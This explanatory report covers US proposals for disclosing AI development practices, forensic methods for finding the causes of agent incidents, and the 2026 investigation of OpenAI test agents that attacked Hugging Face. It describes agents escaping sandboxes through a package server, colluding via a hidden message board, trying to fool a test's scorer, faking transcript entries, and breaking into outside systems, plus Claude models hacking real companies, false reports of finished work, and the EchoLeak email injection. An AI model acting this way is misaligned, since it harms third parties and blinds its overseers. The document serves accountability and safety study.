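The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) would require companies that make the largest models to publish information about how they train them, even if there has been no incident. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs unveiled it on 26 March 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would decide what companies must disclose, working with the Commerce Department, NIST and the White House science office, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

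Beyer says he wants insight into how companies train and test their models, without making them give away their "secret sauce". That suggests public summaries, perhaps somewhat fuller than those California requires for training data. A description of the training method might mention that Alder was trained on programming tasks, but it probably wouldn't describe individual reward changes, which a company could reasonably call secret.

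Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, thinks the bill would help standardise what the big developers already publish. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, expects companies to be wary of letting the agency write the rules. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, sees the bill mainly as a way to create more lawsuits against AI companies. Much of this would depend on how detailed the disclosures were, because a vague summary would be of little use to plaintiffs or investigators.

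### Figures on automated research

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that AI developers file quarterly figures on the automation of their research. If automation changed materially between filings, a developer would have four business days after discovering the change to report it. ARI borrowed this timetable from US securities law, under which public companies file quarterly reports and disclose certain major events within days. The requirements would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

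The filings would centre on numbers that someone else can audit. One is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four disclosure categories. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI work was equivalent to, but only as a supplement. They would also report the share of autonomous outputs that a person had examined, and whether human oversight was meaningful. The criteria for meaningful oversight include whether people can and do step in before AI outputs feed into further research, and whether the work arrives slowly enough for them to assess each piece.

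Suppose AI agents design 600 experiments for Alder's successor in one quarter, and staff examine 60 of the designs. The filing would report a review rate of 10%, and might add that agents used 30% of the computing power in that category. The regulator could see from these figures that people were checking little of the work, but not which experiment led to a new reward or why anyone thought the reward was a good idea.

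To defend the 10% figure, though, the developer would need to show which 60 designs its staff had examined. Here ARI's proposal comes closest to requiring a research log. Developers would have to maintain internal records and would face penalties for failing to keep those the law mandates. If a filing raised concerns, the regulator could examine the developer or send in an accredited outside examiner with access to those records. ARI does not specify what the records must contain. The detailed rules would create a research log for the automated part of the work if they demanded an entry for every autonomous output, with its result and reviewer, rather than only the totals.

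The filings would be confidential. The public would get summaries for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, plus an annual report combining information from all the companies. ARI's October framework on the same subject appeared while Jay Clayton's White House task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers, as DiMolfetta reported.

In a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and colleagues ask for much of the same information but would leave most of it voluntary. They ask companies to publish, for example, how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, how often people review each type of task, and what data goes into training. They oppose legal mandates for these disclosures. Instead, they want Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, along with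 incident reports, whistleblower protections, and publication of model behaviour specifications.

A behaviour specification sets out the values and rules a developer wants its model to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs. If Alder's specification required the model to admit when work was unfinished, the model's false report of a completed repair was a failure of training, and an investigator could start looking for the cause there. The specification wouldn't reveal the March change, but it would show what the developer intended.

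ARI and the Institute for Progress disagree about whether companies would publish research information without a legal duty. Fist and colleagues want to restore an older norm, noting that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020 and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. ARI argues that disclosure must be mandatory because developers have an incentive to keep their internal use of AI private. Recent practice supports ARI's view. In the audit described earlier, the average model release met well under half of the documentation criteria, and Fist and colleagues themselves describe public disclosure about the science of AI development as minimal. It isn't obvious why companies would start disclosing more now, when competition is stronger.

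A federal mandate also has a precedent. In January 2024, the US government used the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to gather information privately about frontier AI development. That September, it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, but never finalised it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, falls between the two. Developers would share "appropriate" measurements of recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI development) with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would work out how to measure self-improvement, and outside assessors would periodically check the companies' numbers. The proposal does not call for developers to preserve the research records used to produce those numbers, although assessors would presumably need to see some of them.

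OpenAI's blueprint is narrower on incidents than GovAI's proposal, because it would require reports only of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". If "deployed" means released to customers, the rule would not cover an unreleased model that escaped during a test, and at least one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. OpenAI wrote the blueprint about six weeks before the breach. It has since asked California to broaden the state's law, so the blueprint may no longer reflect the company's position.

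### The proposals compared

By mid-October 2026, Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections, according to CNA. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | What developers would record or report | Who would see it | Trigger | Research log? | Status |
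|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Incident notices, including for internal models | Commerce Department; Congress for the most serious | Discovery of an incident, or of certain abilities; seven days | No | In the House since June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Short incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk; safety framework | Commerce Department; the public for the framework | 72 hours for incidents; periodic summaries | No | In the House since July 2026 |
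| Anthropic's draft | Incident reports; safety plans; reports on new models | Commerce Department; the public | Major incidents; new models | No | Private draft, under revision |
| GovAI's brief | Preserved data, which lawmakers would specify; reports of incidents and near misses | Authorities and independent investigators | Incidents and near misses, including in training | Depends on the list | Recommendation |
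| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Tamper-resistant logs; preserved evidence; root cause analysis | The developer; the three agencies if it chooses to share | Control incidents and near misses | For agents' actions, if logging covers research | Voluntary, since October 2026 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Information about training, which the FTC would specify | The public | Making one of the largest models | No; summaries likely | In the House since March 2026 |
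| ARI's blueprint | Figures on automated research and human review; internal records | Regulator; limited public summaries | Every quarter; four business days for material changes | Possibly, depending on later rules | Blueprint |
| Institute for Progress | Research figures (voluntary); risk management, incidents and behaviour specifications (mandatory) | Mostly the public; the government for incidents | Publication; incidents | No | Recommendation |
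| OpenAI's blueprint | Safety framework; measurements of self-improvement; incidents with deployed models | The public; CAISI; outside assessors | Periodic assessment; incidents | No | Blueprint |

### Publishing evidence instead of conclusions

Most of these proposals let the developer decide what its evidence means and report its conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face breach, argues that this is the wrong thing to ask for at present when the risk is that people lose control of AI systems. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a test of its behaviour may only have learned to do well on that test. Companies' claims about this risk are also too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. An auditor who checks such a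 claim may therefore establish very little.

Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much as possible of the basis for their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the investigator was not lying, but they could form their own view without relying on the investigator's judgement.

A risk summary for a hypothetical model, Alder, might state that it seldom passes off unfinished work as finished. The evidence might be that testers gave Alder 200 repairs it could not complete, and that it claimed success in 14 of them, compared with three before the March reward change. Some readers might accept 7% as "seldom", but others would notice that the rate had more than quadrupled and ask what happened in March, which they could not do from the summary alone.

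Cotra expects three benefits. AI companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it. Social and legal obstacles to sharing with competitors make this hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about safety standards. Publishing the evidence would also expose careless or overly friendly evaluators, since other experts could check their work. She accepts that intellectual property and limited staff time make full openness impossible. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not publish its prompts or code.

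Her argument counts against rules that require only summaries, including most of the incident and risk provisions in the table. It also challenges ARI's confidential filings, which would inform the government but not outside scientists. It doesn't quite support research logs, though. A company that publishes evidence about risk has to decide beforehand which risks matter. A log also records choices that seemed harmless at the time, and one of those may turn out to have caused an incident.

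### Would the information be useful?

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that disclosure mandates can backfire by producing information that isn't much use. He was discussing a proposed national database of AI incidents in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (December 2025). He said overly broad requirements would burden developers and the companies that use their systems, and could lead to lawsuits. He prefers a focused approach to critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

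Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the nonprofit that proposed the database, replied that companies could investigate root causes better if they could see several similar incidents together. She also thinks a well-designed system would reduce legal risk, because a company that had learned from reported incidents could show a court that it had acted responsibly. That should help a company that fixed its problems more than one that recorded a warning and ignored it.

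Her proposal is closer to Thierer's position than it first appears. It would require reports of high-consequence events, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, but keep reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. GovAI would require reports of near misses, so Thierer's concern about volume applies more strongly to its plan.

Other supporters of the database stress the harm that comes from having too little information. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, says that when companies hide security problems, the attackers may be the only ones who know about them. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, warns that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused. The Institute for Law & AI, though not replying to Thierer, has made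 the related argument that companies understand the technology and its risks far better than governments do, and that mandatory reports of serious events would narrow that gap.

These replies support reporting serious incidents, which Thierer largely accepts, more than they support regular filings about research. ARI's figure for the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work would be easy enough to audit, but a regulator could receive it every quarter without learning whether any of that work was dangerous. The figure on human review seems more useful, because a falling rate would be a clear reason to ask questions.

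Thierer's objection is weaker against a duty to preserve records. A regulator has to process every report it receives, but nobody needs to read research logs kept by the developer unless there is an incident to explain. Most of Alder's logs would never be useful, and an investigator would need only the entry for March. The developer would still have to pay for storage and security, and lawmakers would have to decide how many years of records are worth keeping when few of them will matter.

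## Which records does an investigator need to find the cause of an incident?

To explain why an AI agent caused harm, an investigator usually needs the full transcript of the run, a working copy of the same model version, and a record of how the developer built and changed the model. Victims and outside experts can often work out what happened without the developer's help. Finding out why is harder, and sometimes even a developer with all its records can't determine the cause.

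Suppose an architecture firm uses Alder as an agent on its office network. A manager asks it to clear old project files off a shared drive that is nearly full. Alder deletes 3,000 files, including the only drawings of a building still under construction. The manager never said what counted as old, which could explain the loss. So could the developer's update, nine days earlier, to the software around the model. Another possible cause is that, months before the update, the developer gave Alder an extra reward during reinforcement learning for finishing tasks quickly, which may have taught it to skip checks.

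The investigator has to preserve the evidence, identify the exact version of Alder, reconstruct events, reproduce the behaviour, trace it to a design or training decision, and test the proposed fix. These steps need different records, and which ones matter most depends on the kind of cause.

### Classes of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that aviation and other fields use to analyse human error, and they sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes.

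- **System factors** are development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. Alder's speed bonus and its software update both belong here.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or misleading information. The manager's vague request is one.
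- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures during the run. The agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out an action wrongly. The label does not imply that agents think as people do.

Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two classes. An investigator who finds that Alder did not check when anyone last opened the files therefore still has to find out why.

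Some system factors are easy to find. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to its system prompt. An investigator with the old and new prompts could have found the change by comparing them. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025. The company thought several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination.

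Ezell and colleagues link each class of cause to the records that could reveal it. The user's request helps only with contextual factors, and change logs help only with system factors. The model's written reasoning and its actions can help with all three. They want developers to keep:

- activity logs with every input and output, for the scaffolding as well as the model, marked with times and version identifiers
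- documentation of the system's design, training, evaluations and safeguards
- a change log for each new version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding
- details of tool use, including what the agent attempted, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and afterwards.

This list would cover Alder's update and probably its speed bonus. It does not explicitly include abandoned experiments or the reasons for a change, so it is less complete than a research log.

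The activity logs might also not be kept long enough. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period, which developers could extend for an investigation or for riskier uses such as financial decisions. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. For some approved customers, the developer agrees to store nothing unless the law requires it. If the architecture firm only notices the missing drawings after six weeks, a log of the deletion that was kept for 30 days will be gone.

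### Preserving the evidence

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI investigation by how fast it disappears. This adapts the computer forensics rule of collecting the most short-lived evidence first.

| Evidence, most short-lived first | When an investigator can get it |
|---|---|
| Working memory of the AI chips | Rarely, and usually only if someone set up a capture beforehand |
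| The full text given to the model, including instructions and retrieved documents | If the system logged or intercepted it |
| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | If a capture was running at the time |
| Ordinary memory of the server running the agent | In principle, though the tools for reading it are immature |
| Logs of requests and responses | If logging was switched on |
| The document store that the agent searches | Usually, but its contents keep changing |
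| Saved records of the agent's actions, and its memory | If the agent's software keeps them |
| Checkpoints and weights | Easily, for whoever holds them |
| Training data and the record of how the developer made the model | Usually only with the developer's cooperation |

The evidence nearest to the people an incident harms disappears within moments unless someone arranged to capture it, and the developer usually keeps the stable evidence that could best explain the cause.

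The ranking describes how evidence is lost through inaction, but developers also delete records on purpose. A preservation duty would therefore have to require developers to turn on some logs before an incident and stop them from deleting older records.

If nobody did either, the investigator can still collect whatever users saved, the victim's server logs, and any weights the developer kept. These may be enough to show the damage and when it happened.

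### Access and the exact version

The evidence an investigator can preserve depends on their access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide into three levels. White-box access includes the weights, training data, settings and the pipeline that produced the model. Grey-box access covers the records of a system in use, such as prompts, logs, tool calls and the document store, but not the model's internals. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. In practice, investigators often have a mixture, such as the weights without the training data.

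In one hypothetical example, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has grey-box access and can show that a suspicious entry in the document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The model's developer has white-box access and links the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The regulator has black-box access and can show that the assistant misbehaves systematically, but can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what someone fed it.

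The regulator also learns that the company has already updated the model, so any new test may examine a different system from the one that caused the harm. To address this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings, document store and serving software that produced it.

For Alder, a version number in the activity log would help, but it might identify only the model. The investigator also needs to know which scaffolding was running, because the update nine days earlier changed it. Without a reliable version record, the investigator could compare the time of the deletion with the developer's release notes and assume that the update had reached this customer. That assumption could easily be wrong if the developer releases updates gradually.

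This scheme of access levels and evidence is still a proposal, and nobody has tested it across a set of real investigations.

### Reconstructing events

To reconstruct an incident, an investigator matches the transcript against the logs of every tool and server the agent touched. The victim's records alone can show much of what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its analysis of the July breach. Those records show how the attack was carried out, but not why the agents began it.

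Public information also left part of the cause unclear in EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter out the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The model's written reasoning might help to show which happened.

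But a model's written reasoning can also mislead an investigator. During tests of hacking ability, several of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems because a misconfiguration had given them internet access. The models often wrote that they were in a simulation, and in July Anthropic said it appeared that they had believed this. After a longer investigation, it decided that their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its written reasoning.

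Preserved transcripts also help establish how often a type of incident has happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and it discovered a fourth incident only when gathering material for METR. The company could correct its count because the missed transcripts still existed, but an index of which tests had internet access would probably have helped it find them sooner.

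### Reproducing the behaviour

A model can act differently each time it is in the same situation, so investigators use resampling. They restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, change part of its input, and compare its actions across many runs.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software, because it thought nothing was real. If so, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's apparent belief that it was in a simulation was therefore a poor explanation for the attack.

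Another Claude model, which Anthropic used internally for research, stopped its attack once it had identified the target as real. But when Anthropic resampled the run, the model continued the attack most of the time. An investigator who read only the original transcript would have overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

Resampling requires the exact model and the complete text it received. A faithful reproduction may also need the random seed, the server settings, and the state of each tool and document store. Ezell and colleagues suggest that for severe incidents, developers should let investigators work on site or use a special connection to the model. Investigators without that access can test a public version or build a substitute that imitates the original. Their findings will be weaker, because the substitute may behave the same way for a different reason.

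### METR's questions, and the search through training

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. Propensities are tendencies to behave in certain ways. METR wants AI companies to log misalignment incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, deep investigations of the worst ones.

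According to The Decoder, METR would ask which models took part in the misbehaviour, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. It would also ask how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, whether several copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigator can't answer the last question from logs, which record only what happened, and has to run the model to find out.

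The other questions concern root causes. METR would ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its causes. For this, METR seeks permission to:

- run all the models involved, and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments needed to reconstruct events
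- interview staff
- search the training data with prompt-based classifiers, which are language models that label each item according to a written description.

Such a search could show how often Alder deleted files without checking during training, and whether it scored well when it did. If it regularly scored well, that would be a strong lead. But similar behaviour in the training data doesn't prove that training caused it. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggested that the environments were not directly rewarding it. The company examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause.

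Investigators can estimate mathematically which training examples influenced a behaviour, or compare a model's weights with those of a version known to work properly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators of a cause, not as proof. For large models, these methods are often approximate and hard for outsiders to repeat.

A more direct test is ablation, which METR recommends for especially thorough investigations. The developer retrains the model without part of the training data and checks whether the behaviour changes. An investigator can test a reward the same way. For Alder, the developer could go back to the checkpoint from just before the speed bonus and repeat the rest of the training without the bonus. The developer would need the old checkpoint, the training environments, the code, the settings and a lot of computing power.

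According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said in October that people running outside experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee working on similar questions. OpenAI has since agreed to outside assessments on narrower terms. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, so its criticism calls for some caution, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

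METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner. An investigator who has no access to training but can run several saved checkpoints may still find the stage at which the behaviour appeared. Without checkpoints, an investigator has to rely on interviews and public documents, and will probably only be able to list possible causes.

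### Testing the fix

The situation that reproduced the failure is also a good place to test a fix. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that, like the one in the Mythos 5 incident, had no solution within its permitted scope. In this simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

That is a large improvement, though its meaning is uncertain. In the simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to real systems.

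Anthropic also tested whether alignment training environments, which are meant to teach the model good conduct, could explain the improvement. When it added more of them, the model showed less biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had held back from training. This is evidence that the remedy works, even though the company never found the source of the problem.

Outsiders can test a fix by rerunning the original task on the updated product. If the failure no longer occurs, they still won't know whether the developer removed the cause or added a filter that catches this one case. For EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues wanted the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences so that investigators could judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate.

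### Who or what deleted the drawings?

The architecture firm's investigator begins with the change log and finds that the update shortened long file listings by leaving out the date each file was last opened. The scaffolding's activity log confirms that Alder received the listing without those dates. The update may therefore have caused the incident, but Alder could have looked up the dates itself or asked the manager what "old" meant.

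Next, the investigator rebuilds the drive with dummy files, using the firm's index of names and dates, and runs the original task 200 times. Alder deletes drawings for current projects in 60 of them. The investigator then returns to the original setup and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Records needed | Runs with wrong deletions, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Transcript; exact model and software; index of the drive | 60 |
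| The request says "projects finished before 2020" | The same | 6 |
| The old software, with dates in the listing | Change log; saved copy of the old software | 10 |
| A checkpoint from before the speed bonus | Training log; saved checkpoint | 16 |

Restoring the old software prevents most of the wrong deletions, and so does making the request clearer, so neither the update nor the manager's wording fully explains the loss. It seems to have required a vague request, a listing without dates and a model that tended not to check. The developer might cite one row of the table to blame the manager, and the manager might cite another to blame the update.

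The result for the older checkpoint is the hardest to interpret. The training log shows that the speed bonus was added along with 400 new environments, any of which could have changed how Alder handles files. The older checkpoint is also less capable, and may delete fewer drawings because it often stops before finishing the job.

A complete log would record the size of the bonus, the date it began, and the reason for it. It might also include a colleague's warning that the bonus could discourage checking. The investigator would then know where to look first, and a court might care a great deal about the warning. But the log only records what the developer did, and what the model learned from it is spread across billions of weights. Even if the warning was sensible, the bonus may not have caused the missing drawings.

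The developer retrains Alder from the older checkpoint, keeping the new environments but leaving out the bonus. The new model makes wrong deletions in 44 of 200 runs, compared with 60 for the original. Even if the bonus had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen. The investigator can easily reduce this uncertainty by running each model a few thousand times.

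Training also has a random element. Two models trained with identical settings but different random seeds might make wrong deletions in 25% and 33% of runs. If a model trained with the bonus and one trained without it differed by that much, testing those two models more often would not show whether the bonus or chance caused the difference. The developer would have to train several models with the bonus and several without it. For a large model, that could cost more than the lost drawings were worth, so the investigator might reasonably stop before this step.

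The developer can restore the dates to the file listings that same week, which cuts wrong deletions from 30% of runs to 5%, even if no one has proved what the bonus did. Alder may still skip checks in tasks that don't involve file listings, such as cancelling orders or closing accounts, so the developer would need to test those before deciding whether to retrain the model.

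## How did the investigations of the 2026 agent incidents go?

OpenAI was slow to notice in 2026 that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It knew of the Hugging Face breach by 17 July, after Hugging Face had published a notice, but did not connect it to its own agents. On 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, an alert about other agent activity led to an investigation that revealed the connection the next day. Outside investigators later established in detail what the agents had done, although they only had nearly complete records 25 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' involvement. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

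An investigation can lose time at five stages. Detection lasts until someone notices that something has gone wrong, and attribution lasts until someone establishes which system did it and whose it was. Access is the wait for the records, and analysis is the work of explaining what happened and, if possible, why. Notification is the time between the developer finding out and telling the people affected. The stages can overlap, and their timing differs between organisations. Hugging Face, for example, detected the breach about a week before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

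### How the Hugging Face breach unfolded

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but all the agents could download software from a shared package server running Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents escaped their sandboxes through this server.

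The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on the server. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both activities around that time.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the server as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic brought the server down late on 4 July.

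While investigating the outage, responders found the administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, replaced it, and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

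The responders had known about the message board since 27 June, so the problem seems to have been that nobody told the right people. A rule about keeping logs would not have fixed that alone.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's package server |
| 27 June | OpenAI receives an alert, investigates, and lets the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The server fails; responders find the compromise |
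| 6–7 July | OpenAI replaces the server and restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | An alert about other agent activity leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
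| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees to an outside inquiry |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

### Hugging Face's own investigation

Hugging Face detected the breach by using language models to sort through its security data and connect suspicious signals. Accounts differ on when this happened. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It also says the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder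 within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests an early warning may have gone unanswered over the weekend.

The company then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines. The company estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days.

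This first pass gave Hugging Face a timeline and a list of stolen credentials. On 27 July it published a fuller reconstruction, based on the agents' logs from a code sandbox they had used outside OpenAI. The company sorted the actions it had recovered, dated 9 to 13 July, into about 6,280 clusters, according to excerpts skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets, apparently connected to hacking tests.

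Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later changed its account of how long the attack had lasted and what the datasets were. On 30 July it also corrected its statement about third parties to make clear that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face was probably right to publish its first notice within days and revise it as the evidence improved. A rule that penalised every early mistake would encourage companies to delay disclosure.

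### Matching the two halves of the evidence

Hugging Face could see what the attackers had done, but not who they were. It reported the breach to law enforcement, and its notice of 16 July said it did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. For three days, the two companies were in contact about the breach without knowing that OpenAI had caused it.

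An alert about a different incident led responders to credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and systems. On 19 July, agents in separate test runs broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC, and responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours later. They found the credentials in files the agents had stored on an outside service.

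On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says this was how OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Each company held part of the evidence, so attribution was quick once they compared it.

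By OpenAI's account, it took nine days to tell Hugging Face, eight of them before the alert of 19 July. Tom's Hardware's headline says ten days, which is roughly right but could mislead readers about the cause of the delay. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* likewise cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next, although California officials later concluded that state law had not required a report.

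OpenAI says its current monitoring, which checks agents' written reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This deserves some caution, because an incident is easier to catch when you already know what it looks like. But if the claim is even roughly true, the agents' reasoning already contained the evidence needed for earlier detection, and nobody was checking it.

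Containment also took longer than the public timeline suggests. OpenAI had reported shutting down everything that used the main model's family by 23 July, but it then found another checkpoint from that family still running and shut it down on 29 July. With an up-to-date register of checkpoints and their uses, OpenAI would probably have found it sooner.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI faced demands for more information as soon as it disclosed the hack. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted to know how it had happened. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Five days later it agreed to let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour.

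*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation that followed, by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data and work with what the company supplied.

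The investigators' access to records was far from complete at first. They began their initial visit, from 29 to 31 July, with about 80 transcripts. OpenAI provided around 200 more when they asked, and gave them the full set of message-board entries late on the last day. The investigators submitted a draft that warned readers not to draw confident conclusions from it.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

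OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some were already in the earlier set, so the investigators had about 1,300 in all. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. This time they traced all but one of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely author.

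The extra records changed the findings. The investigators had planned only one visit, but they didn't learn until the third that some agents had managed to fake entries in their own transcripts. The faked entries appeared in about 7% of the transcripts and were always small tests.

The final report describes the events in detail. Roughly 1,200 agents joined the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to look for a way to cheat.

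The report could be finished in that time only because AI agents did most of the reading, and the investigators warn that they could not catch all of the agents' errors.

### What the investigators could not see

The message board posts from before 6 July were missing. OpenAI told the investigators that replacing the package server had erased them. The investigators saw one transcript from before the replacement, and had to accept OpenAI's word that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

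It isn't clear how much was lost. OpenAI's report says it preserved the old server's storage on 5 July, and it quotes a message that an agent left on 12 May, so some of the earlier record must have survived, whether in that storage or in agents' transcripts. The two accounts may be consistent, for example if the stored copy did not include the messages, but neither report explains this.

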